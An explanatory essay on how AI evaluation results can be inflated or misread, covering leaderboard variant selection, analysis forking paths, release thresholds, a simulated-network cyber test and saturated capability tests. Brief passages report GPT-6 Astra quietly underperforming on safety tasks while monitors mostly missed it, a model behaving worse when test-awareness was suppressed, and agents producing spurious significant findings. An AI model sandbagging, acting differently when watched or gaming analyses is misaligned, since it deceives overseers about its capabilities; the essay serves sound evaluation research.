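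When versions also differ in quality, as they usually do, part of the winner's lead is real. If the true scores have a standard deviation of τ and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, then on average τ² / (τ² + σ²) of the lead is real. If τ and σ were both 3.2 points, the best of ten versions would score about 77% but have a true rate of about 73.5%.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It converts the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their scores:

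P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A) / 400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of ten points to winning about 51%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that companies could test several unreleased variants of a model under anonymous names and publish only the score of the one they chose. Between January and March 2025, Google tested ten variants, and Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4, or 43 counting the separate leaderboard for models that read images.

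#### How large the gain was

Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of testing more variants, but they report inconsistent gains: about 100 points for ten variants in their summary, and about 50 points for 20 in the main text. The 100-point gain would require a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants, and the 50-point gain about 27.

They also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

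LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the simulated gain depends on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would fade as new votes came in. It also says that the scores of the identical copies differed by no more than the expected noise.

A rough calculation supports the operators on the size of the effect. When two models are evenly matched, one point of score changes the chance of winning by about 0.14 percentage points. The standard deviation of a win rate after n votes is 50/√n percentage points, so the standard deviation of a score is about 347/√n points. This is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. Multiplying by the expected lead gives the gain from selecting among identical variants:

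| Identical variants | Gain after 1,000 votes each | Gain after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Noise alone therefore can't produce a gain of 50 or 100 points. Gains that large require variants that really differ in how many votes they win, and a company that releases the best one has a better product by that measure. LMArena also makes this argument.

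The operators' point about the identical copies does not answer the criticism, because a company that submits several variants and keeps the highest score is exploiting ordinary noise. Even a small gain can matter on this crowded leaderboard, where four models ranked between the two copies. A variant may also win votes without being better at anything else.

The two sides also disagreed about who could use private testing. Singh and colleagues saw no academic laboratory using it and concluded that only some providers knew about it. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit several variants. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on it.

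#### The later rules

Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a provider can test at once, for example to three. The operators did not adopt either proposal. The site, now called Arena, introduced a "preliminary" label in September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The label applies to any model that the site tested anonymously before release, until enough new votes come in.

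Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets providers test several variants, see the results privately, and withdraw a variant during testing. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules.

New votes reduce the bias, but more slowly if the site keeps the old ones. If a variant was chosen on the basis of 3,000 votes and the site adds 2,000 new ones to them, 60% of the original gain remains. Counting only the new votes would remove the gain entirely. The label also doesn't show how many variants the company tried, which readers need to know to estimate the gain.

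Each private variant collected its own votes, so the companies were selecting among new runs. Arena has also rescored sessions it had already recorded. In October 2026, it stopped measuring how quickly agents recover from failed commands and began counting failures per command instead, and many models moved in the ranking. Arena explained that the old measure ignored sessions without errors, so an agent that never failed got no credit. This is a good reason for the change, whichever models benefit. Arena also promised to publish past scores under the new definition, which would let readers compare the two measures.

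### One question and 2,430 experiments

Vaccaro's anchoring experiment shows how much results can vary when a researcher keeps the same question but changes the set-up. The anchoring index measures how far the model's estimates move toward an arbitrary number, called the anchor, and an index of 0 means the anchor had no effect.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Model | 9, from three families |
| System prompt | 3: a human-like persona, an incentive, or neither |
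| Distance of the anchor | 3: high, medium or low |
| Way of presenting the anchor | 3: as a comparison, embedded in the text, or incidental |
| Estimation question | 5 |
| Outliers | 2: include or exclude |

These options combine into 2,430 specifications, or complete sets of choices. Across them, the index ranged from below zero, which means that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

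Only the outlier rule is purely a choice about analysis. The other five choices combine into 1,215 experimental conditions, each of which needed its own runs. An evaluator therefore can't use most of the range to judge how much the results from one fixed set of logs could change.

Once someone has run all the conditions, they can choose which to report without any new runs. Vaccaro gives the example of a researcher who reports "consistent evidence" of anchoring across three models from different families. There are 84 ways to choose three models out of nine, so the consistency may come from which models were chosen rather than from a robust finding.

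The range also reflects both arbitrary choices and real differences. One model may be susceptible to anchors while another is not, and an anchor may have more effect when the question is about an unfamiliar quantity. A wide range makes it risky to generalize about "language models", but it doesn't mean that every result is noise. Vaccaro draws no conclusion about whether anchoring in these models is real.

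### AI analysts with different beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, ran an experiment closer to the evaluator's situation, in which the data never changed. They gave AI agents existing datasets and one question about each, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Every agent used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and was told to analyse the data rigorously. The only difference was a short paragraph describing the agent's prior belief, for example that immigration undermines or strengthens support for welfare.

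Each agent worked in ten rounds. In each round, it fitted ten statistical models, looked at the results and decided what to try next. After 100 models, it chose one to report. On each of four questions, the researchers ran 20 agents for each of two opposing beliefs, which produced 160 reports.

In an earlier study of the immigration question, 42 research teams analysed the same survey data, and their conclusions tended to match their views on immigration. Estimates from teams with opposing views differed by 0.028 on average, meaning 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population. The corresponding gap for the agents was 0.020, or 72% of the human gap when calculated from unrounded figures.

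The agents' opposing conclusions did not depend on a real effect. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any true relationship, a gap of 0.008 remained. They found similar gaps with a different model and when they told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate.

#### Where the gap came from

The records of all 100 attempts show that agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap between their results grew over the ten rounds as they explored different kinds of analysis, and it grew again when they chose which model to report.

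For example, two agents found similar small negative effects in simple models. The agent with the anti-immigration belief treated this as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The other suspected that differences between countries had distorted the result and decided to control for them. Controlling for them is reasonable, but the choice is a forking path because the agent might not have thought of it if the first result had been positive.

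Reading the final reports would not have exposed the problem. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports. People checked 40 of the reports in panels of three, and most of the panel agreed with the AI reviewer on 31 of them. But the human reviewers agreed only weakly with each other, so the line between a sound and a flawed analysis was uncertain.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports that AI analysts that preferred different methods reached different but defensible conclusions from the same data.

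Miao and colleagues only reanalysed existing data, so their result applies directly to a fixed set of logs, though their experiment did not use evaluation logs. An evaluator who hopes that an agent will pass is in a similar position to the agents with assigned beliefs. Searching is also quick and cheap, as each run of 100 models took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

#### Replaying the analyst

Agents may search even harder when their instructions encourage it. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from a test fixed in advance. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but this did not solve the problem because which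 tests they ran also depended on the data.

An AI analyst has one advantage over a human, which is that researchers can reset it and run it again. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct the p-value. They give the agent many random subsamples of the same data and record how often it chooses its original analysis again. They then calculate

λ = P(chooses the analysis, given a result at least as favourable) / P(chooses the analysis)

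By Bayes' rule, the chance of a result this favourable, given that the agent chose this analysis, is λ times the original p-value. In one application, an agent was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis when the result was significant (λ = 2.42), even though it had tried to limit its own search. The correction would raise a p-value of 0.03 to 0.07. In simulations, it brought the false positive rate close to 5%.

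The method works on existing data, so an evaluator could use it when an AI agent analyses old logs. It requires that the agent's choices be stable enough to estimate and that the prompt not depend on the results. If a person read the agent's first answer and asked for another analysis, the correction would not account for that person's influence.

### Different labels for the same texts

Evaluators who use a scanner to label behaviour in logs must also choose a model and a prompt. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much such choices matter in social science. They took 37 labelling tasks from published studies, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen language models labelled the texts using 199 prompts, five to seven per task.

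The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. A conclusion counted as wrong if only the models' labels or only the human labels showed a significant difference, or if both did but in opposite directions. The error rate, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest.

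Only the labels changed, not the texts, so for an evaluator this is reanalysis. Rerunning a scanner with a different prompt requires new model calls but no new agent runs.

#### Choosing the labels that give the desired result

The risk of a wrong conclusion is much higher when someone can try every combination of model and prompt and choose which one to report. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination produced a false positive. Of the hypotheses with a real difference, 98.1% had at least one combination that missed it, and 68.3% had at least one that reversed its direction.

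Restricting the choice to the seven best models reduced the share of cases where a false positive was possible to 69.7%. A single combination from this group gave a false positive about 27% of the time. At that rate, four independent attempts would produce at least one false positive in about 70% of cases, so the combinations for each task, of which there were at least 35, produced false positives about as often as four independent attempts would. One reason is that the models often make the same mistakes, so trying more of them adds fewer new errors. Another is that some hypotheses are harder to get wrong than others.

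Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, call the practice of adjusting prompts until the results confirm a hypothesis "PARKing", short for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes". They advise against using language models for most data analysis. That would rule out most scanners, and people can't read every log of a large evaluation.

#### Why accurate labels can mislead

On one task, Baumann and colleagues found labels with a high F1 score (0.93) that still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. This can happen when a scanner makes more mistakes on one group than on another.

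Suppose two agents each break a rule in 50 of 500 runs. The scanner catches 45 of the first agent's violations but only 25 of the second agent's, because the second agent describes its actions differently. The scanner labels 97% of the 1,000 runs correctly, but the agents appear to break the rule at rates of 9% and 5%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). An evaluator should therefore check a scanner's accuracy separately for each agent.

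The error rates need some care because the models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now old, and larger models did better. The conclusions drawn from the human labels are also uncertain. If the human labels gave a p-value of 0.049 and the model's labels gave 0.051, the study would count an error even though the results are practically the same. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold but also occurred far from it.

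Human labels gave the best protection against false positives. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was about 10%. But a small sample misses many real differences, so this works best when a false positive would be worse than a missed difference. Baumann and colleagues also recommend listing the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them.

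### Multiverse analysis

In a multiverse analysis, the researcher lists the reasonable options at each step, runs the whole analysis for every combination of options and reports all the results. A specification curve shows these results from lowest to highest, with the choices behind each one.

*Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) describes how the psychologist Steegen and colleagues introduced multiverse analysis by reanalysing a study of the menstrual cycle, relationship status and women's political preferences. They found that the result was highly sensitive to choices such as who counted as "single".

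Bell and colleagues brought the method to machine learning, where researchers disagreed about whether Adam or stochastic gradient descent, two training methods, produced more accurate models. They trained networks with many combinations of two settings. Gradient descent produced more accurate models over a wide range of learning rates (the size of each training step), but Adam did better at low ones. This explained the disagreement better than another single comparison could have. They had to train new networks for every combination, but an evaluator with logs can often calculate a multiverse from the existing grades.

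#### A multiverse for the returns agent

The online shop has three choices to make about its 200 runs. It can keep or drop the four ambiguous tasks, give no credit or half credit when the agent gave up or handed over the customer, and subtract nothing or one extra success for each forbidden refund. Suppose that all 17 failures on the ambiguous tasks were cases of giving up or handing over. The eight scores, in order, are:

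| Score | Ambiguous tasks | Credit for handing over | Penalty per forbidden refund | Reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72.0% | Keep | None | 1 | No |
| 75.0% | Keep | None | 0 | No |
| 78.3% | Drop | None | 1 | No |
| 81.7% | Drop | None | 0 | Yes |
| 83.0% | Keep | Half | 1 | Yes |
| 85.8% | Drop | Half | 1 | Yes |
| 86.0% | Keep | Half | 0 | Yes |
| 89.2% | Drop | Half | 0 | Yes |

A reader who saw only the 89.2% would think the agent had passed easily. The full table shows that the result depends on the choices, most of all on partial credit.

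#### Who decides what is reasonable

The agent passes in five of the eight versions, but that share depends on which options the evaluator lists, so it isn't a 63% chance that the agent is good enough. The share can change even when the logs stay the same. If the shop rejected partial credit, the agent would pass in one version out of four. If the shop instead allowed credits of a quarter and three quarters in addition to the current options, the agent would pass in 12 out of 16.

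Someone who wants a particular answer can therefore get it by choosing which versions to try, instead of choosing which result to report. Even careful researchers have to decide which versions to try. In a second study, on the number of examples a network processes at each training step, Bell and colleagues discarded more than half of their 224 training runs, mostly because the networks had not reached 99% accuracy on their training data. They did not vary that cut-off.

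Miao and colleagues tried to make the list less dependent on one person by having agents with opposing and neutral beliefs generate it. For the immigration question, the agents produced 4,392 analyses that passed the AI review, and 71% of these gave a negative effect. They defined the "m-value" of a reported result as twice the share of the analyses that are at least as extreme in the same direction. The m-value describes how unusual a result is across different analyses of the same data, rather than across different datasets as a p-value does.

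The human teams reported 897 analyses. If these had been typical of the analyses on the agents' list, about 5% would have had m-values below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Miao and colleagues consider the excess consistent with selective reporting. They repeated the calculation with another model's analyses and got the same classification for 93% of the human results.

But an unusual analysis can be the right one. The most influential choice was whether to measure the number of immigrants living in a country or the number arriving. Using the number living there strongly favoured negative results, while using arrivals favoured positive ones. If the agents had used one measure more often because it was easier to find in the data, results based on the other would have looked extreme. Two AI models may share such habits, so their agreement is limited evidence that the list is fair.

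Vaccaro suggests fixing the list of options in advance, together with a rule for combining the results, such as reporting the worst case. This stops an evaluator from changing the list to suit the result, though someone still has to justify each option.

The shop can defend some of its options better than others. The 80% mark was for requests resolved without help, so the four versions with partial credit don't fit it. In the other four, the agent passes only if the shop drops the ambiguous tasks and subtracts nothing extra for forbidden refunds.

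## Deciding whether a system is ready for release

Even with all eight scores for its returns agent, the online shop might not know whether to use it. That decision also depends on the job the agent will do, how much harm each kind of failure would do in that job, which safeguards surround the agent, and how good a result the shop requires.

Suppose each return the agent resolves saves $4 of staff time, and each one it abandons or hands over costs $1 in repeated work. At the rates in the logs, 1,000 requests would lead to 750 resolved returns, 220 unresolved ones and 30 forbidden refunds. The shop could have its staff approve every refund, which would cost $500 and stop nine out of ten forbidden refunds.

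| Average loss per forbidden refund | Result with the agent alone | Result with staff approval |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | $980 gain | $2,100 gain |
| $100 | $220 loss | $1,980 gain |

The agent succeeds in 75% of runs in all four cases, but in one of them the shop would be better off without it. Even the $980 gain is uncertain, because six forbidden refunds in 200 runs are compatible with a true rate from 1.1% to 6.4%, if the runs are independent, and the gain from using the agent alone falls to zero at about 4.6%. Real customers may also learn that arguing works, a risk discussed in the persuasion analysis of the airline logs.

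*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that the readiness of an agent that is right in 80% of cases depends on whether people can identify the other 20%, and on how much it costs to check them.

### Thresholds in safety frameworks

When a developer releases a powerful model, the worst failures may harm people who never chose to use it. Leading developers therefore publish safety frameworks, which describe dangerous abilities and the precautions each level of ability requires.

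OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for cybersecurity, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Reaching such a threshold doesn't necessarily prevent a release, but it changes which safeguards the developer needs. Astra, then an upcoming OpenAI model, did well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out Critical, and it treated that uncertainty as a reason for precautions. Under this rule, a developer needs evidence that a model is below the threshold before it can forgo the precautions.

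### The UK's test on a hardened network

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results that bear on the Critical threshold. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how three OpenAI models did in the institute's hardest simulated company network. According to its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model can find and follow a route through such a network by itself when nobody has planted one.

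The institute calls the network Zero Energy. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and took five months to design, build and secure. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
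|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

News reports often gave a time of five hours and a cost of $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that these figures come from GPT-6.2 Astra's single best run. That run shows how quickly and cheaply the model can succeed, while the medians show the time and cost of a typical success.

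A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, so excluding it is reasonable. The other 11 runs all succeeded, which puts the model's true success rate in this set-up above 76%, at 95% confidence. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would lower that limit to 66%, but the results would still clearly show that the model can do the task.

The results support the claim that both Astra models, with their cyber safeguards off and some initial access to internal systems, can compromise a hardened but unattended network of this kind without human help. They don't establish whether the models could do so with safeguards on, without initial access, or against a monitored network or one of a different kind.

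| Condition in the test | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| No security team watched or responded | Whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do real damage on a defended network |
| A setup error gave the models extra internal access, though no login credentials | Whether they could have broken in from outside |
| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | How they would do on a typical company network |
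| The cyber safeguards were off | What a member of the public could do with the released product |

Not all of these conditions made the test easier. Thesis9 points out that a small network has less to navigate but also fewer ways in. The models also had no internet access. The institute plans to test an outside start and an inside start separately in the next version, which would show how much the setup error mattered.

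Even so, the evidence has advanced since April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier simulation called The Last Ones. That network was small, weakly defended and had a planted route. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that the institute was not certain whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The earlier networks lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and the tests did not penalize models for actions that would set off alerts. Zero Energy added automated security controls but no human defenders, so the question about defended networks is still open.

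The institute thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models as Critical. The results fit the part of the Critical definition about new attacks on hardened targets, although the extra starting access makes them weaker evidence for an attack "from start to finish". A test on one simulated network provides little evidence about whether the models can find flaws in many real systems, but the definition requires only one of the two abilities.

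#### Evidence about the safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with the Critical rating. It told *The Guardian* that it had tightened the safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help and would vet anyone who wanted broader access. The case for release therefore depends on those safeguards, which the institute had deliberately left out of its test.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attacks that the safeguards would stop could be lower, because an attacker could rephrase a refused request. If each version had an independent 8.5% chance of getting an answer, five attempts would produce at least one answer 36% of the time. The share could also be higher, because one answer may be of little use to an attacker, and OpenAI monitors accounts and applies stricter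 limits to those it considers high risk. A claim that the system is ready for release would need evidence about how all these protections work together.

### When tests can no longer rule out a danger

Anthropic faced a different problem in February 2026, when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required the precautions of AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4) for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic used automated tests to rule out that a model had reached this threshold. It reasoned that a model that could do the job would pass the tests, so a model that failed was below the threshold.

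Passing such a test is much less informative than failing it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being above the threshold before testing, and every model above the threshold passes. If 20% of the models below the threshold also pass, a pass raises the chance to 36%. If 95% of them pass, it rises only to 10.5%. The test is then saturated, meaning nearly every model passes and the result no longer separates those above the threshold from those below it.

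Anthropic acknowledged in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research, which "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out ASL-4 level autonomy" (quoted in *The Memo*, 2026). On one task, the model achieved a 427-fold speedup using an experimental scaffold. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the task's threshold was 100-fold and that the card associated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work.

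Anthropic nevertheless judged that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold and released it with ASL-3 protections. Most of the automated tests were saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Their estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. This wide range suggests that they were doing very different work or measuring the gain in different ways.

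According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic argued in its risk report of the same month that if Opus 4.6 can't easily replace the company's own entry-level researchers, the risk that it will automate dangerous research in any field is very low. Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for other fields because AI research is the field it knows best. Asking employees is also a sensible response to saturated tests, since people who use a model every day can judge long projects that an automated test would miss.

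But the survey was weaker evidence than its 16 answers suggest. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report to make clear that one respondent never directly answered a central question. The question was whether the model had less than a 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for a junior employee within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold or tools. A "yes" is not very reassuring either, because 16 people who each put the chance at 40% would all answer "yes". The respondents also worked for Anthropic, which wanted to release the model, and may have shared the same blind spots.

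*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* objects that the decision rested on the survey and qualitative impressions instead of hard test results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agrees with the decision to release the model under ASL-3 but thinks the process for making such decisions has broken down. Mowshowitz adds that other developers' processes are worse.

Replacing a saturated test becomes post-hoc framing if a developer sees an uncomfortable result, turns to another kind of evidence and only then decides what would count as reassuring. To prevent this, before anyone tries the new model, the developer could choose the respondents and the exact question, and state which answers would block the release. It could also have an outside group such as METR collect the answers.

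Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has since shifted the emphasis from yes-or-no thresholds towards overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In May 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable one. An overall assessment can draw on more evidence, but outsiders will find it harder to tell what result would have stopped the release. A comparison with an earlier model helps only if the earlier assessment was sound and the new model has similar users and safeguards.

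### Why danger and safety claims need different evidence

When testing whether a system can do something dangerous, it is right to look for the best set-up, because attackers will look for it too. In other cases, trying many set-ups and reporting the best one usually exaggerates what a system can do. The 427-fold speedup, for example, was relevant to Anthropic's threshold even though it came from an experimental scaffold, but it would be misleading in an advertisement for the model's everyday performance.

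The two kinds of claim differ in how many set-ups they cover:

- **Danger:** in *at least one* set-up that an attacker could use, the system can do the harmful task.
- **Safety:** in *every* set-up that people are likely to use, the rate of harm stays below the threshold.

One confirmed success is enough to support the claim that a system is dangerous. If a model completes a harmful task in 2% of runs with one scaffold and 60% with another, the 60% is the relevant figure. The evaluator should still measure that rate again on new runs, because the higher of two rates may be partly luck, but the successes already confirmed remain evidence of danger.

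A safety claim needs evidence about the worst plausible case, so reporting the most reassuring result undermines it. The shop's six forbidden refunds amount to 3% of all runs or 12% of failed runs, and they give a safety score of 0.985 if each counts as medium severity. A vendor could truthfully report whichever figure sounds safest. The shop should instead choose the measure based on what would hurt it, which is probably money lost per 1,000 customers.

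A low score on a dangerous task is weaker evidence than a high one. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, but the institute notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A model may also hold back. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on some safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

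Good behaviour in a test can be similarly misleading. Mowshowitz's second post on *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) discusses an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. Some kinds of misbehaviour, including cooperation with harmful instructions, then increased modestly. Mowshowitz infers that the model may be somewhat more willing to assist misuse in real conditions than ordinary tests suggest.

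A developer that treated every worst-case result, obtained without safeguards, as a description of its product might withhold a useful tool from people who defend networks. OpenAI gives approved security users a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 and monitors its use. A release decision therefore requires knowing both what the model can do without safeguards and how much of that remains available to each group of users with safeguards on.

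### Setting minimum results first

#### Reliability profiles

Two proposals from 2026 would make it harder to choose the pass mark after the runs. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft, want banks to attach a testable claim to each agent they use. The claim is that the agent works reliably within a boundary, which has four parts. For the shop's agent, they might look like this:

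| Part of the boundary | Question | Returns agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | How much does it do alone, and who takes over? | It handles whole returns and asks staff when unsure |
| Operational design domain | Where may it work? | Domestic orders under $200 |
| Action classes | What may it do, and what is off limits? | It may issue refunds within 30 days but may not change prices |
| Control envelope | What contains it? | Software blocks refunds after 30 days |

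The boundary determines the tests and the failure thresholds. A profile also includes "floors", or minimum results, and failing a safety floor blocks the profile however high the average performance is. If the shop had set a floor of at most 1% forbidden refunds, its agent would have failed whether the evaluator calculated its score as 72% or 89.2%. The shop would also have known in advance that 200 runs were too few, because supporting a 1% limit takes at least 299 runs with no forbidden refunds.

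The other parts of the claim can fail too. A claim that staff supervise the agent fails if the records show them approving everything without checking, and a claim about a control fails if the control is documented but not in place. A new model, an extra tool or a weaker control can also void a profile or narrow what it covers.

Hsu and colleagues distinguish three levels of assurance. At the first, a bank asserts the claim from its own evidence. At the second, it tests the agent in the environment where the agent works. At the third, a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests. These levels matter because a bank can follow a common format and still set an undemanding floor. For example, a bank that saw a 3% error rate and then set its floor at 4% could still fill in the form correctly. Anyone relying on the profile should check when the bank set the floor and why that level of failure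 is tolerable.

#### READY

Chatrath and colleagues include human oversight in the test. Their framework, READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), assesses the agent together with the people who check its work. An organisation first defines a successful outcome and sets a target for reliability. It then runs the agent on a set of cases and compares possible oversight policies, such as sending every answer below a certain confidence to a person. For each policy π, let R(π) be the share of cases that end successfully, C(π) the average cost, including human time, and Y the target. READY chooses the policy that has

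the lowest C(π), subject to R(π) ≥ Y

READY chooses the policy using only part of the data, called development data. It then freezes the policy and tests it on held-out cases that were not used in the choice. The system qualifies only if the held-out cases give statistical support for the target. This guards against accepting a policy that did well only by luck.

The researchers tried READY on 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audits. In one type of audit, the agent had to read a patient's records and decide whether an acute kidney injury had developed within 48 hours of a CT scan. Two systems had almost the same accuracy but needed different amounts of human review to reach a target of 76%:

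| System | Accuracy alone | Share of cases needing human review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% |

A hospital using GPT-5.4 would have to review 96 more audits per 1,000. Differences like this can arise when one agent's confidence predicts its mistakes better than another's does. Suppose two agents each make 27 mistakes in 100 cases. If the 30 least confident answers include 20 of the first agent's mistakes but only eight of the second's, reviewers who corrected every mistake in those 30 would raise the first agent's accuracy to 93% and the second's to 81%.

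The review figures are surprisingly high, because perfect reviewers could raise either system to 76% by checking only about 12% of cases at random. The rest of the reviewing must come from other requirements, such as a stricter definition of success, an allowance for reviewers' mistakes or a margin for statistical uncertainty. The 76% target is for comparing systems, and a hospital should not necessarily accept it.

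READY can often reuse stored logs. If a person only accepts or takes over the finished work, an evaluator can apply each policy to the saved runs and calculate what would have happened. The shop could compare rules for which refunds need approval this way, provided that approval is the last step. If a member of staff steps in halfway through, the customer and the agent will react, so the shop needs new runs or a simulation. The shop's evaluator has already read the failed runs, so the logs can help choose a rule but can't serve as the held-out test.

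Old logs may also lack the necessary details. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, scored sets of logs by the share of twelve kinds of information they preserved. Four sets that looked alike scored between 0.458 and 0.833. In an artificial example of a release check, the original log failed with a score of 0.542, while a version with better recording passed with 0.667, a difference of one and a half items out of twelve. None of the logs recorded enough to replay a decision under different permissions or monitoring. Before the shop compares approval rules, it should check that its logs contain the facts staff would have needed, such as the delivery date, the refund amount and the policy version in force at the time.

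## What registration changed in medicine and psychology

A floor such as the 1% limit on forbidden refunds protects against hindsight only if the organisation can't quietly change it later. Medical researchers faced the same problem with clinical trials and responded by registering each trial's plan in public. ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US register, opened in 2000. Psychologists and economists took up the practice in the 2010s.

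### Heart trials before and after 2000

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Before publication, research teams had registered none of the 30 trials published before 2000 but all 25 of the later ones. Registering a trial meant declaring its primary outcome, the main measure of whether the treatment works.

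| Result on the primary outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant difference | 12 (40%) | 22 (88%) |
| Significant harm | 1 (3%) | 1 (4%) |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If their teams had been free to present that measure as the main result, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a benefit, about the same share as before 2000. This calculation assumes every team would have switched measures, so it gives an upper limit on what registration prevented.

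Many other things changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin considered several rival explanations.

| Rival explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Later trials compared drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos | 60% of earlier trials and 64% of later ones used a placebo |
| Companies had less influence on later trials | Companies helped to fund or supply 23 of the 25 |
| Researchers had fewer promising drugs to test | Nearly all the treatments had done well in earlier studies |
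| Ordinary care improved, leaving less room for benefit | Kaplan and Irvin accept that this may explain part of the fall |
| NHLBI became more involved in designing trials | It took direct part in nearly 80% of later trials, but few earlier ones |

The list of trials also helps to rule out the explanation that later trials measured outcomes that are harder to improve. More than half of the earlier trials measured something like blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, while most later trials counted deaths, strokes or heart attacks. But among the trials that counted such events, 7 of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and only 1 of 21 did afterwards.

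The results for deaths from any cause suggest that something besides registration also changed. Researchers have little freedom in how they count deaths, yet five of the earlier trials found that the treatment significantly reduced them, and at most one later trial did. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.29).

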